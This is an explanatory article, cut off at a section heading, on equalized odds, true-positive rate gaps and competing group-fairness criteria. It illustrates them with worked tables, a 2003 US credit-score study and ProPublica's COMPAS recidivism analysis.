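# Equalized odds and true-positive rate gaps as measures of fairness, and what they leave out

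## The error rates and the main ways of comparing groups

Equalized odds is a statistical fairness criterion for classifiers, models that sort people into two classes, such as those who will repay a loan and those who won't. A classifier meets it when its error rates are the same in every group defined by a protected attribute such as race, sex or nationality. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only that, among people who turn out to belong in the positive class, the model identifies the same share in each group. The true-positive rate gap measures how far a model falls short of equal opportunity.

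Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use such models to help make decisions. Anyone can compute these measures to check a model for discrimination, without knowing how it works, if they have each person's group, the model's prediction and the recorded outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who named equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call measures of this kind "oblivious". Quite a few disparities leave no trace in those three pieces of data, so the measures can't detect them.

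### Four cells

We can sort the people in one group both by what the model predicted and by the recorded outcome, the value in the data that serves as the right answer (also called the label in machine learning). "Positive" means only that the value is coded as 1.

| | Model predicts positive | Model predicts negative |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome positive | True positive | False negative |
| Recorded outcome negative | False positive | True negative |

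The base rate is the share of the group that falls in the top row, and the selection rate is the share that falls in the left column. The other rates stay within a single row or column:

- True-positive rate (TPR): among people whose recorded outcome is positive, the share the model predicts positive. One minus this is the false-negative rate.
- False-positive rate (FPR): among people whose recorded outcome is negative, the share the model predicts positive.
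- Positive predictive value (PPV): among people the model predicts positive, the share whose recorded outcome is positive.

The rows and columns matter to different people. The top row matters to someone who would have repaid a loan but was denied one. A lender that wants to know how many of its approved borrowers will default needs the left column.

Suppose a model makes predictions about two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second have a positive recorded outcome.

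| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| PPV | 80% | 50% |

The model has the same error rates in both groups and is right for 800 of every 1,000 people in each. But a positive prediction is correct 80% of the time in the first group and only 50% of the time in the second, because the groups have different base rates. The second group has 800 people with a negative outcome and the first has 500, so the same 20% false-positive rate produces 160 false positives in the second group and 100 in the first. The second group also has fewer true positives, so false positives make up a larger share of its positive predictions.

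### Five criteria

In the usual notation, A is the protected attribute, Y is the recorded outcome and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the prediction. The letters a and b stand for any two groups. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the model predicts to be positive. The terms after the bar specify which people the share is calculated over.

Equal opportunity means equal true-positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

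Equal opportunity protects only people whose recorded outcome is positive. Equalized odds also requires equal false-positive rates, which apply to people with Y = 0, so it covers everybody. The example model satisfies both criteria. A perfectly accurate model always would, and Hardt and colleagues count this as a main attraction of their definition. But a model that ignored the applicants and tossed a coin would also satisfy equalized odds, so meeting the criterion doesn't show that a model is any good.

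Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across all members of each group, regardless of their actual outcomes, Y. The example model fails this test because it selects 50% of the first group and 32% of the second. To raise the second group's rate to 50%, the model would have to select 500 people from a group in which only 200 have a positive outcome. At least 300 of those selected would be false positives, so the group's FPR would be at least 37.5%. Lowering the first group's rate to 32% would mean selecting 320 people from a group in which 500 have a positive outcome, so its TPR could not exceed 64%.

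Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even the perfect predictor when base rates differ. They also cite an objection from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), who argue in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a company could choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from another, and still satisfy demographic parity if it selected the same percentage of each. Both objections assume that Y can be trusted. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* that it often can't be, for instance when the "right answers" in a recruiting data set are the past decisions of biased recruiters. They think comparing selection rates is more suitable in that situation because it doesn't use Y.

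Predictive parity means equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Here the people who count are those the model selected, whatever became of everyone else. The example model fails again, with 80% against 50%.

Calibration within groups applies one step earlier. Many models first produce a score R between 0 and 1, and the user then picks a threshold above which the score becomes a positive prediction. The score is calibrated within groups when, for every score s and every group a,

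P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = a) = s

If a score is calibrated within groups, then 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 should have a positive outcome. Calibration is easy to confuse with predictive parity, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once somebody applies a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, everyone above it in one group scores 0.9, and everyone above it in the other scores 0.6. The PPVs are then 90% and 60%, even though the score is calibrated in both groups. Calibration also tends to conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ, a problem that became famous through COMPAS, a risk score for American criminal defendants.

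These criteria have other names in the literature. Demographic parity is also called "statistical parity" or "independence", and equalized odds is also called "separation". "Sufficiency" covers a family of conditions close to calibration and predictive parity. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) reasonably complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

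### From criterion to gap

A model either meets a fairness criterion or doesn't, and real models almost never meet one exactly. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, therefore separates criteria from metrics, which measure how far a model falls short as a difference or a ratio between groups. The TPR gap is a difference, and in the example it is zero.

With more than two groups, the common practice is to report the largest difference between any pair. The online teaching text *Group Fairness Metrics* gives an example with invented hiring data. The model's TPR is 81% for men, 74% for women and 64% for non-binary applicants, so the reported gap is 17 percentage points. The gap doesn't show which groups are at the extremes, or that women also have a lower TPR than men. It is also less certain than it looks, because only 14 of the non-binary applicants in the test data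 had "hired" as their recorded outcome, and a single changed prediction among them would move their rate by seven points. Splitting the data further, such as by gender and race together, makes groups this small more likely.

### When a positive is a burden

Suppose a model has a TPR of 80% in one group and 60% in another. If a positive prediction leads to a loan, the second group has a grievance, because the lender turns away 40% of its creditworthy members, compared with 20% in the first group. If a positive prediction leads to a fraud investigation, the same gap favours people in the second group who commit fraud, because they are less likely to be investigated than those in the first.

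When a positive prediction is a burden, the people with the strongest complaint are usually those who did nothing wrong but were predicted positive, and the false-positive rate measures how often this happens. Zafar and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to choose between rates. They suggest equal false-positive rates for decisions about jailing people before trial, on the old principle that it's worse to lock up an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. For loans they suggest equal false-negative rates, which is equivalent to equal opportunity.

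A TPR gap can't be interpreted without knowing which outcome is coded as 1. Hardt and colleagues treat Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion, and the name "equal opportunity" makes sense only under that convention. If an analyst codes default as 1 instead, creditworthy applicants whom the lender rejects become false positives rather than false negatives.

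If a positive prediction in the two-group example leads to an investigation, investigators visit 100 innocent people in the first group and 160 in the second, or 10% and 16% of everyone in those groups. Equalized odds still holds because the second group has more innocent people. That might not console its members, and half of the people investigated in that group have done nothing wrong.

Two well-known notions of fairness don't compare group rates. Individual fairness, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, requires a model to treat similar people similarly, given an agreed measure of how similar two people are for the task. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Checking either notion takes more than a four-cell table. Individual fairness needs the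 similarity measure, and counterfactual fairness needs a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of a person's data.

### Where the criteria came from

Most of this is older than machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers began to study whether tests used by colleges and employers discriminated by race. Under an early definition by T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, a test was biased against a group if the formula for predicting grades from scores consistently underestimated the grades of that group's members. Critics including Robert Thorndike objected that a test could pass this check and still produce different false-positive and false-negative rates when the groups' base rates differed.

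*Bias in Selection* (Cole, 1973) proposed an "equal opportunity model" that differs from today's equal opportunity criterion only in notation. It held that people who could succeed if selected should have the same probability of selection whichever group they belong to. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Test scores predict performance by the same formula in both groups, but the minority group scores lower on average. Picking the applicants with the best predicted performance admits 4.5% of the minority group and 23.9% of the majority. Cole's model sets a lower cutoff for the minority group and admits 16.4% of it and about 21% of the majority, which gives applicants who could succeed a 32% chance of a place in both groups.

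This leaves the selecting institution with somewhat more failures. In the worst of Cole's five cases, the share of selected applicants expected to succeed drops from 88% to 81%. Cole thought the institution should bear that burden. Under the usual methods, a group for which the test predicts poorly can lose places because of the test's weakness, and Cole saw no reason why applicants should suffer for an institution's failure to find a better predictor. Hardt and colleagues defend their criterion on much the same grounds, apparently without knowing of Cole's earlier work, since they don't mention it in their discussion of related work.

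Robert Linn described predictive parity in the same year, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described equalized odds in 1976, but none of them recommended the criterion they described. Then the research largely stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attributed this to the number of competing definitions and the lack of a clear way to decide when to prefer one over another. Several participants had already concluded that the choice depended on values, which statistics couldn't supply. Looking back in 2001, Cole wrote that there had been "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness".

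The error-rate criteria returned in 2016 in two independent papers. Zafar and colleagues coined the term "disparate mistreatment" for any difference between groups in a classifier's misclassification rates. The term covers more than equalized odds because it includes the overall error rate and the shares of positive and negative predictions that are wrong, as well as the false-positive and false-negative rates. In the two-group example, the false-positive, false-negative and overall error rates are the same for both groups. However, half of the second group's positive predictions are wrong, compared with a fifth of the first's, and 6% of its negative predictions are wrong, compared with 20% of the first's. Hardt and colleagues used only the false-positive and false-negative rates, which are calculated among people with the same recorded outcome, and showed how to adjust an existing score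 so that its predictions would equalize these rates across groups.

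## Credit scores and the definition of equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues used loans to argue for equalized odds, with repayment as the positive outcome and approval as the positive prediction. The criterion lets a lender approve a smaller share of a group in which fewer people repay. But the share of repayers the lender approves must be the same in every group, and so must the share of defaulters.

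Hardt and colleagues point out that equalized odds allows a perfectly accurate model, which demographic parity may rule out, and that it gets easier to satisfy as a model becomes more accurate. The same work can therefore improve both fairness and accuracy. Deleting race from the data achieves much less, because other features often reveal it.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalizing true-positive rates moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker. Suppose a credit score predicts repayment poorly in one group. The group's reliable borrowers then look much like everybody else in it, and a profit-maximizing lender turns many of them away. If the lender has to approve the same share of repayers in every group, it must accept more risky applicants from the badly predicted group and absorb the extra defaults. Unlike the applicants, the lender can improve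 the predictions by collecting better data. The argument assumes that the recorded outcome is reliable, which Hardt and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true.

### The link with demographic parity

A group's selection rate combines the repayers and the defaulters whom the model approves:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Under equalized odds, the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's then leaves

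difference in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

In the earlier example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the TPR was 80% and the FPR 20%. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which is the gap between the selection rates of 50% and 32%.

The difference is zero only if one of its factors is zero, meaning either the groups have the same base rate or the TPR equals the FPR. A model with equal TPR and FPR approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so it is useless for deciding who should get a loan.

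*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves this and illustrates it with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications for a full review. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. The table shows three models the bank could use, with the figure for experienced workers first.

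| Criteria the model meets | TPR | FPR | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds and demographic parity | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equalized odds only | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| Equal opportunity and demographic parity | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

The model in the top row does no better than a lottery in which everyone has a 30% chance. The model in the bottom row is useful and has no TPR gap, but among people who won't repay, it preselects young workers at more than twice the rate of experienced workers.

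Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, state the same result in terms of accuracy. When base rates differ, the best classifier that meets both criteria is no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. A useful model therefore has to meet only one of the criteria or partly violate both. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, recommend checking base rates before relying on demographic parity, which some Dutch guidance on profiling requires.

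### Correcting an existing model

In Hardt and colleagues' correction, the lender keeps the trained model unchanged and uses only its output and each applicant's group to change some of the final decisions.

It helps to draw a graph with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. A model that outputs only yes or no gives each group a single point on this graph, and a perfect model would put every group in the top left corner, at (0, 1). For any one group, the lender has four simple policies:

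- Follow the model, which gives the point (FPR, TPR).
- Do the opposite of what the model predicts, which gives (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR).
- Reject everyone, which gives (0, 0).
- Approve everyone, which gives (1, 1).

The lender can also choose among these policies at random for each applicant, using any probabilities. It can then reach every point in the four-sided region whose corners are the four policies, but no point outside it.

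Each group has its own region of achievable true- and false-positive rates. Equalized odds requires all groups to have the same rates, so the lender must choose a point where the regions overlap. The lender assigns a loss to each kind of error and picks the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) formulates the problem for two groups as a choice of four numbers, the probabilities of a yes for each combination of group and original prediction. The expected loss and the fairness conditions are both linear in those numbers, so a linear program can find the best choice.

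Suppose the model's point is (0.1, 0.8) in group A and (0.2, 0.7) in group B. The model makes fewer errors of both kinds in group A. Group A can reach group B's point, which lies inside group A's region, but group B can't reach group A's point, because the highest TPR in group B's region at an FPR of 0.1 is 0.35. The lender therefore leaves group B's decisions as they are and makes group A's worse.

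For each applicant in group A, let the lender keep the model's prediction with probability k, approve regardless with probability u, and reject regardless the rest of the time. To land on group B's point it needs

0.1k + u = 0.2

0.8k + u = 0.7

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.7k = 0.5, so k is about 0.71 and u about 0.13. The lender keeps the prediction in about 71% of cases, approves regardless in 13% and rejects regardless in 16%. If group A has 1,000 applicants and half of them would repay, the results are:

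| Group A | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 400 | 350 |
| Repayers rejected | 100 | 150 |
| Defaulters approved | 50 | 100 |
| Defaulters rejected | 450 | 400 |
| Correct decisions | 850 | 750 |

The lender still makes 450 loans, but twice as many go to people who will default. Around 140 applicants get a different decision by chance, and no one in group B is better off.

Lenders usually have a score, which gives them more options than a yes-or-no prediction. Each threshold produces an FPR and a TPR, and moving the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the ROC curve on the graph. Equal opportunity requires points with the same TPR on every group's curve. If the curves are continuous, the lender can reach those points with one ordinary threshold per group.

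Equalized odds is harder, because all groups must have the same TPR and FPR, and their curves may never cross except at the corners where the lender approves everyone or no one. To bring a well-predicted group down from its curve, the lender uses two thresholds, approving everyone above the upper one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and approving those in between with a fixed probability. At each FPR, the best point available to all groups is on the lowest curve, so the worst-predicted group limits the TPR for every group.

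Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that a model without randomness can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data, so some randomness is usually unavoidable. They also show that building the criterion into training does at least as well as correcting yes-or-no predictions afterwards, and can do better. This is compatible with a theorem in Hardt and colleagues' paper that nothing is lost by correcting afterwards if the lender starts from the best possible score, because a score carries information that a yes-or-no prediction discards.

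The lender also has to know who belongs to which group. Awasthi and colleagues studied what happens when the data used to work out the correction sometimes record the wrong group, but the lender knows each applicant's true group when it makes decisions. If both groups and both outcomes are equally common, and each person's group has the same chance of being recorded wrongly, the correction still shrinks the gaps as long as that chance is below half. If the chance of a mistake varies with the model's predictions, the correction can widen the gaps.

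### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to outcomes like the one in the example. They call it "levelling down" when a fairness method makes a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else.

Their own example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer risk, where patients with a positive prediction get further checks. The system has a lower TPR for Black patients, so it misses a larger share of their cancers. The developers can raise that TPR by flagging more borderline Black patients, but this also causes more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms to accept, the developers can close any remaining gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which does not help Black patients.

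Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to how developers choose models. Developers look for the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have some of these decisions, so raising the worse-off group's TPR a little and lowering the other group's a little reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group's TPR until it matches the other's.

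They ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In both cases the gap narrowed because the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost. These results are milder than the worked example, since one group benefited, but a developer who reports only the gap, as is standard, would miss the other group's loss. They also cite a computer vision study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues in which most methods narrowed the TPR gap while lowering the average TPR of every group.

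One reply is Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives. They recommend the correction only when a lender can't get better features or more data, and they regard the loss it causes as a reason to look for them. Without a fairness requirement, a lender may not find it worthwhile to predict well for a small group. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for even a small group worsen the results for everybody, so the lender has a strong reason to improve them. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites research in which collecting more data improved both accuracy and fairness, which is some evidence that this can work.

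The reply is fairly convincing for a lender that could buy better data but hasn't. Even then, 50 reliable borrowers in group A also lose out until the lender improves its model. The reply is much weaker for cancer screening, where the patients whose cancers go undetected suffer most of the harm and the hospital may have no better data to collect.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", which means setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum TPR of 0.7, the lender in the example would not have to change its decisions for either group. With a minimum of 0.8, it would have to raise group B's TPR, and if it had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it could do so only by approving a third of the group's rejected applicants at random. Group B's FPR would then rise from 20% to about 47%. A minimum rate therefore protects group A but can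 also lead the lender to approve many more applicants who would default, and somebody still has to decide what the minimum should be.

### The test on 301,536 credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores run from 300 to 850, and the data divide people into Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white groups. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months.

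Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their better rates. By this measure, that score corresponded to a default rate of 18%. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even at that default rate. For this lender, approving a defaulter costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as rejecting a repayer. They worked out the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

| Rule | What the lender does | Share of maximum profit |
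|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Sets each group's threshold at the score where 82% of that group repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | Uses one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Sets a threshold per group so that the same share of repayers qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Sets two thresholds per group, with random decisions in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Sets a threshold per group so that the same share of all members qualify | 69.8% |

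The race-blind rule cost the lender almost no profit but left a large TPR gap. Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage, making Black people who would have repaid more likely to qualify than their counterparts in other groups. Equal opportunity removed the gap by definition and cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost.

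Equalized odds cost the lender nearly 20% of its maximum profit, because the scores predicted repayment best for the white majority. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that accuracy to turn away more white defaulters. Equalized odds forbids this, because the lender would then approve a smaller share of defaulters in the white group than in the others. The lender must treat every group as if its scores were as uninformative as those of the worst-predicted group. It also becomes more cautious overall. Hardt and colleagues found that repayers in all four groups had slightly more trouble getting loans than under equal opportunity, which is a small levelling-down effect in real data.

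The profit figures are for a hypothetical lender. People default on at least one account far more often than on a particular new loan, where the default rate was about 2% at a score of 620. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly.

### The accuracy cost in newer studies

More recent work suggests that equalized odds can require a much smaller loss than this. Using data on incomes, criminal defendants (the COMPAS data) and photographs of faces, Chai and colleagues estimated the highest accuracy that a given type of neural network could reach at each permitted size of gap. This maximum stayed almost the same as the permitted equalized-odds gap shrank to zero, but dropped noticeably when they did the same for demographic parity. The result shows only that a large loss may not be inevitable, because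 existing methods may not be able to reach the estimated maximum.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that its method reduced the gap in error rates on the COMPAS data from 24.2 to 13.0 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%. That is a small loss of accuracy for closing nearly half the gap, though closing the remaining 13 points might require a larger one.

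Imposing several fairness criteria at once reduces accuracy more than imposing one. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a test that required demographic parity, predictive parity, equal TPRs and equal FPRs together, allowing a gap of up to 5 percentage points in each. Even an idealized benchmark method lost accuracy, as the conflicts between these criteria would suggest.

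The correction doesn't always narrow the gap, either. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's version of the correction to several data sets. In one model of law school data, the equalized-odds gap between racial groups fell from 0.528 to 0.007. In a model of agricultural business loans, the gap between types of business rose from 0.073 to 0.177. The study is small, and its one researcher set the thresholds on the same data used to train the models, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. They can happen because the method equalizes error rates in the data used to set the thresholds, and new applicants may differ from those in that data.

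Narla's COMPAS results also show that very small groups can greatly change the equalized-odds gap. One model initially had a gap of 1.000, the largest possible. The test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and without these two groups the gap was 0.296.

### Identical statistics with different causes

Hardt and colleagues themselves showed that equalized odds can't distinguish between some very different situations. They constructed two imaginary worlds, Scenario I and Scenario II.

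In Scenario I, members of one group are more likely to repay, and people's repayment habits show up in their financial records. The record is connected to group membership only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the applicant's group to the record, so people with identical records get different scores because of their race, which most people would call profiling. The lender can satisfy equalized odds by using the record alone.

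In Scenario II, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier than the other. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which does not use race but violates equalized odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender has to subtract a number from each applicant's score that depends on their group, an adjustment Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action.

Suppose the groups are coded as +1 and −1, and a lender approves anyone with a score above 0. In Scenario I, the applicant from group +1 has a record worth −0.5, and the applicant from group −1 has a record worth 0.5. The most accurate score adds the group code to the record, giving 0.5 and −0.5, so the applicant with the worse record gets the loan. In Scenario II, the applicant from group +1 has wealth of 0.5, and the applicant from group −1 has wealth of −0.5. Their scores are also 0.5 and −0.5, so the wealthier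 applicant gets the loan. Correcting the scores for equalized odds changes them to −0.5 and 0.5 in both scenarios, which gives the loan to the applicant with the better record in Scenario I and to the poorer applicant in Scenario II.

Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that group membership, repayment, the most accurate score and the corrected score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Every measure that uses only those quantities therefore gives the same result in both, including demographic parity, calibration and equalized odds. An auditor who also saw the applicants' records and wealth would still need to know what caused what to tell the two worlds apart.

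This is the main reason for definitions based on causes, such as the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues. The most accurate score in Scenario I fails that test, since changing an applicant's race would change the score. A score based on wealth may also fail. If race affects how wealthy people become, the same applicant would have had different wealth, and so a different score, as a member of the other group. Anyone who thinks lenders may consider wealth has to argue that this effect of race is acceptable. The two scenarios also show that data alone may not reveal which causal model is right. Hardt and colleagues preferred to avoid causal assumptions. They presented equalized odds as a way to find possible unfairness to investigate, and said that neither passing nor failing it proves anything by itself.

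### Near-identical applicants

Random decisions between two thresholds equalize error rates across groups, but they can look arbitrary to the people involved. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines them on the same 2003 credit data, with the scores rescaled from 0 to 100. In its example, white applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with the lower score is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, although the risk of default is only 1.03 times as high as at 25.

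This conflicts with the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues, which Small and colleagues write as a limit on how quickly outcomes may change from one person to a similar one:

difference in outcomes ≤ L × difference between the people

Two applicants on either side of the random zone's edge can be arbitrarily similar, yet their chances differ by 50 percentage points, so no fixed value of L is large enough. An ordinary threshold has the same defect, but worse, because the chance jumps from 0% to 100%. The random zone adds a long range of scores within which a better score makes no difference to an applicant's chance.

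Small and colleagues also object that some odds are available to only one group. In their example, some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance of a loan, which no white applicant can have, and no Black applicant can have the 50% chance that some white applicants get. They call the absence of such restrictions "equalised individual odds".

Their solution replaces the flat stretch with a curve along which the chance of a loan rises smoothly from 0% to 100%. Equalized odds still holds almost exactly, and accuracy barely changes. Depending on the curve, the white applicant with a score of 49.5 becomes between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25. But the curve can still be steep. With the simplest one, one extra point can raise a Black applicant's chance by up to 22 percentage points. They assume that people from different groups never count as similar, so their guarantee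 doesn't cover a Black and a white applicant with the same score.

Even a smooth curve leaves some decisions to chance. Tang and Zhang worry about this when the stakes are high and argue that such decisions need criteria for individuals as well as groups. Equal opportunity avoids this randomness because it needs only one threshold per group, but people with the same score can still get different decisions if they belong to different groups.

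### Later credit scores

Equalized odds compares decisions with outcomes at one point in time. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) examines how loans later affect borrowers. Repaying a loan will probably raise a borrower's credit score and defaulting will lower it, so an approval can leave a person worse off than a rejection would have.

Their model covers a single round of lending. For each score x, it takes the expected change in score, Δ(x), of a person who gets a loan. The change in a group's average score is then the sum, over all scores, of

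share of the group with score x × chance of approval at x × Δ(x)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that repaying a loan raises a person's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' study breaks even at 82%. If it lowers a group's threshold to reach people with a 75% chance, it loses money on them, but their scores rise by 12.5 points on average. If it also approves people with a 60% chance, it loses more money and their scores fall by 10 points on average. The lender might have to approve these people to close a TPR gap, even though some of those it was meant to help would end up with lower scores.

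Lending more to a group can help it up to a point and then start to harm it. Liu and colleagues draw this as an "outcome curve", which shows when one fairness criterion is better for a group than another. Their experiments with 2003 credit scores agreed with the theory under several assumptions about bank profits and score changes. In Hardt and colleagues' results, the equal opportunity thresholds always lay between the profit-maximizing thresholds and those for demographic parity. When a group's threshold is lowered, demographic parity is therefore more likely than equal opportunity to lower it past the point where more lending harms the group. Whether either criterion does so depends on how heavily a default counts against the borrower, which error rates don't measure.

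Liu and colleagues also consider having the lender directly try to improve a group's scores while limiting lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) takes this further with a training method that searches for an accurate model whose later effects on people stay within set limits. A lender can combine those limits with ordinary fairness criteria such as equalized odds. The method requires data on how past decisions later affected people, which the lender wouldn't need to calculate a TPR gap.

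## COMPAS risk scores and the conflict with calibration

COMPAS is a commercial score, made by Northpointe, that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to commit another crime. Here a positive outcome is a new arrest within two years, and a positive prediction is a higher-risk rating. Unlike in the lending examples, where a positive prediction brought a loan, a positive prediction here can count against a defendant when a judge decides on bail or a sentence. A false positive is someone who got a higher-risk rating but was not arrested again within two years.

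In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused the score of racial bias. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The article opened with two people booked for thefts of about $80. An 18-year-old Black woman with a few juvenile misdemeanors scored 8 out of 10 and faced no new charges in the next two years. A 41-year-old white man with armed robberies on his record scored 3 and later went to prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. Northpointe replied, also correctly, that in the same data a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants.

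### The Broward County figures

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the 11,757 people scored at the pretrial stage, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. It then matched names and birth dates to court and jail records and removed people with less than two years of follow-up. This left 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

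Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. It didn't count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing as reoffending. The base rates and TPRs below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
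| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| TPR | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The true-positive rate was about 20 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, but this did not benefit them. Both kinds of error favoured white defendants. White defendants who did not reoffend were less likely than their Black counterparts to be rated higher risk, and those who did reoffend were more likely to be rated low risk.

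The choice of cutoff doesn't explain the difference. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive, Black defendants with no new arrest were about three times as likely as their white counterparts to have such a score. COMPAS has a separate score for violent crime, with FPRs of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. That score was a poor predictor for everyone, since only a fifth of the people it flagged had a new arrest for violence.

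Northpointe's defence rests on the bottom row of the table. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants were rearrested, so the rating did not overstate the risk of Black defendants compared with white ones. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that the PPVs were about equal at this cutoff and at higher ones. Black and white defendants with the same score also had about the same rearrest rate. This is calibration in a looser sense than the earlier definition, because a COMPAS score of 7 isn't a probability of 0.7, but a judge can still read a 7 the same way for both groups.

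Without calibration, a score of 7 might mean a 60% risk in one racial group and a 40% risk in another, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. COMPAS scores were not calibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that, among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

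*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the published base rates are too high because a mistake with the cutoff date left too large a share of reoffenders in the data. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake inflates the PPV but has little effect on the FPR and false-negative rate, because each of those is calculated only among people with the same outcome. If the excess of reoffenders was proportionally the same in both groups and at every score, the corrected base rates should be about 42% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants, and the PPVs about 54% and 50%. There would still be a large gap in FPRs, a small gap in PPVs and different base rates, which is the pattern behind the dispute.

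### Chouldechova's identity

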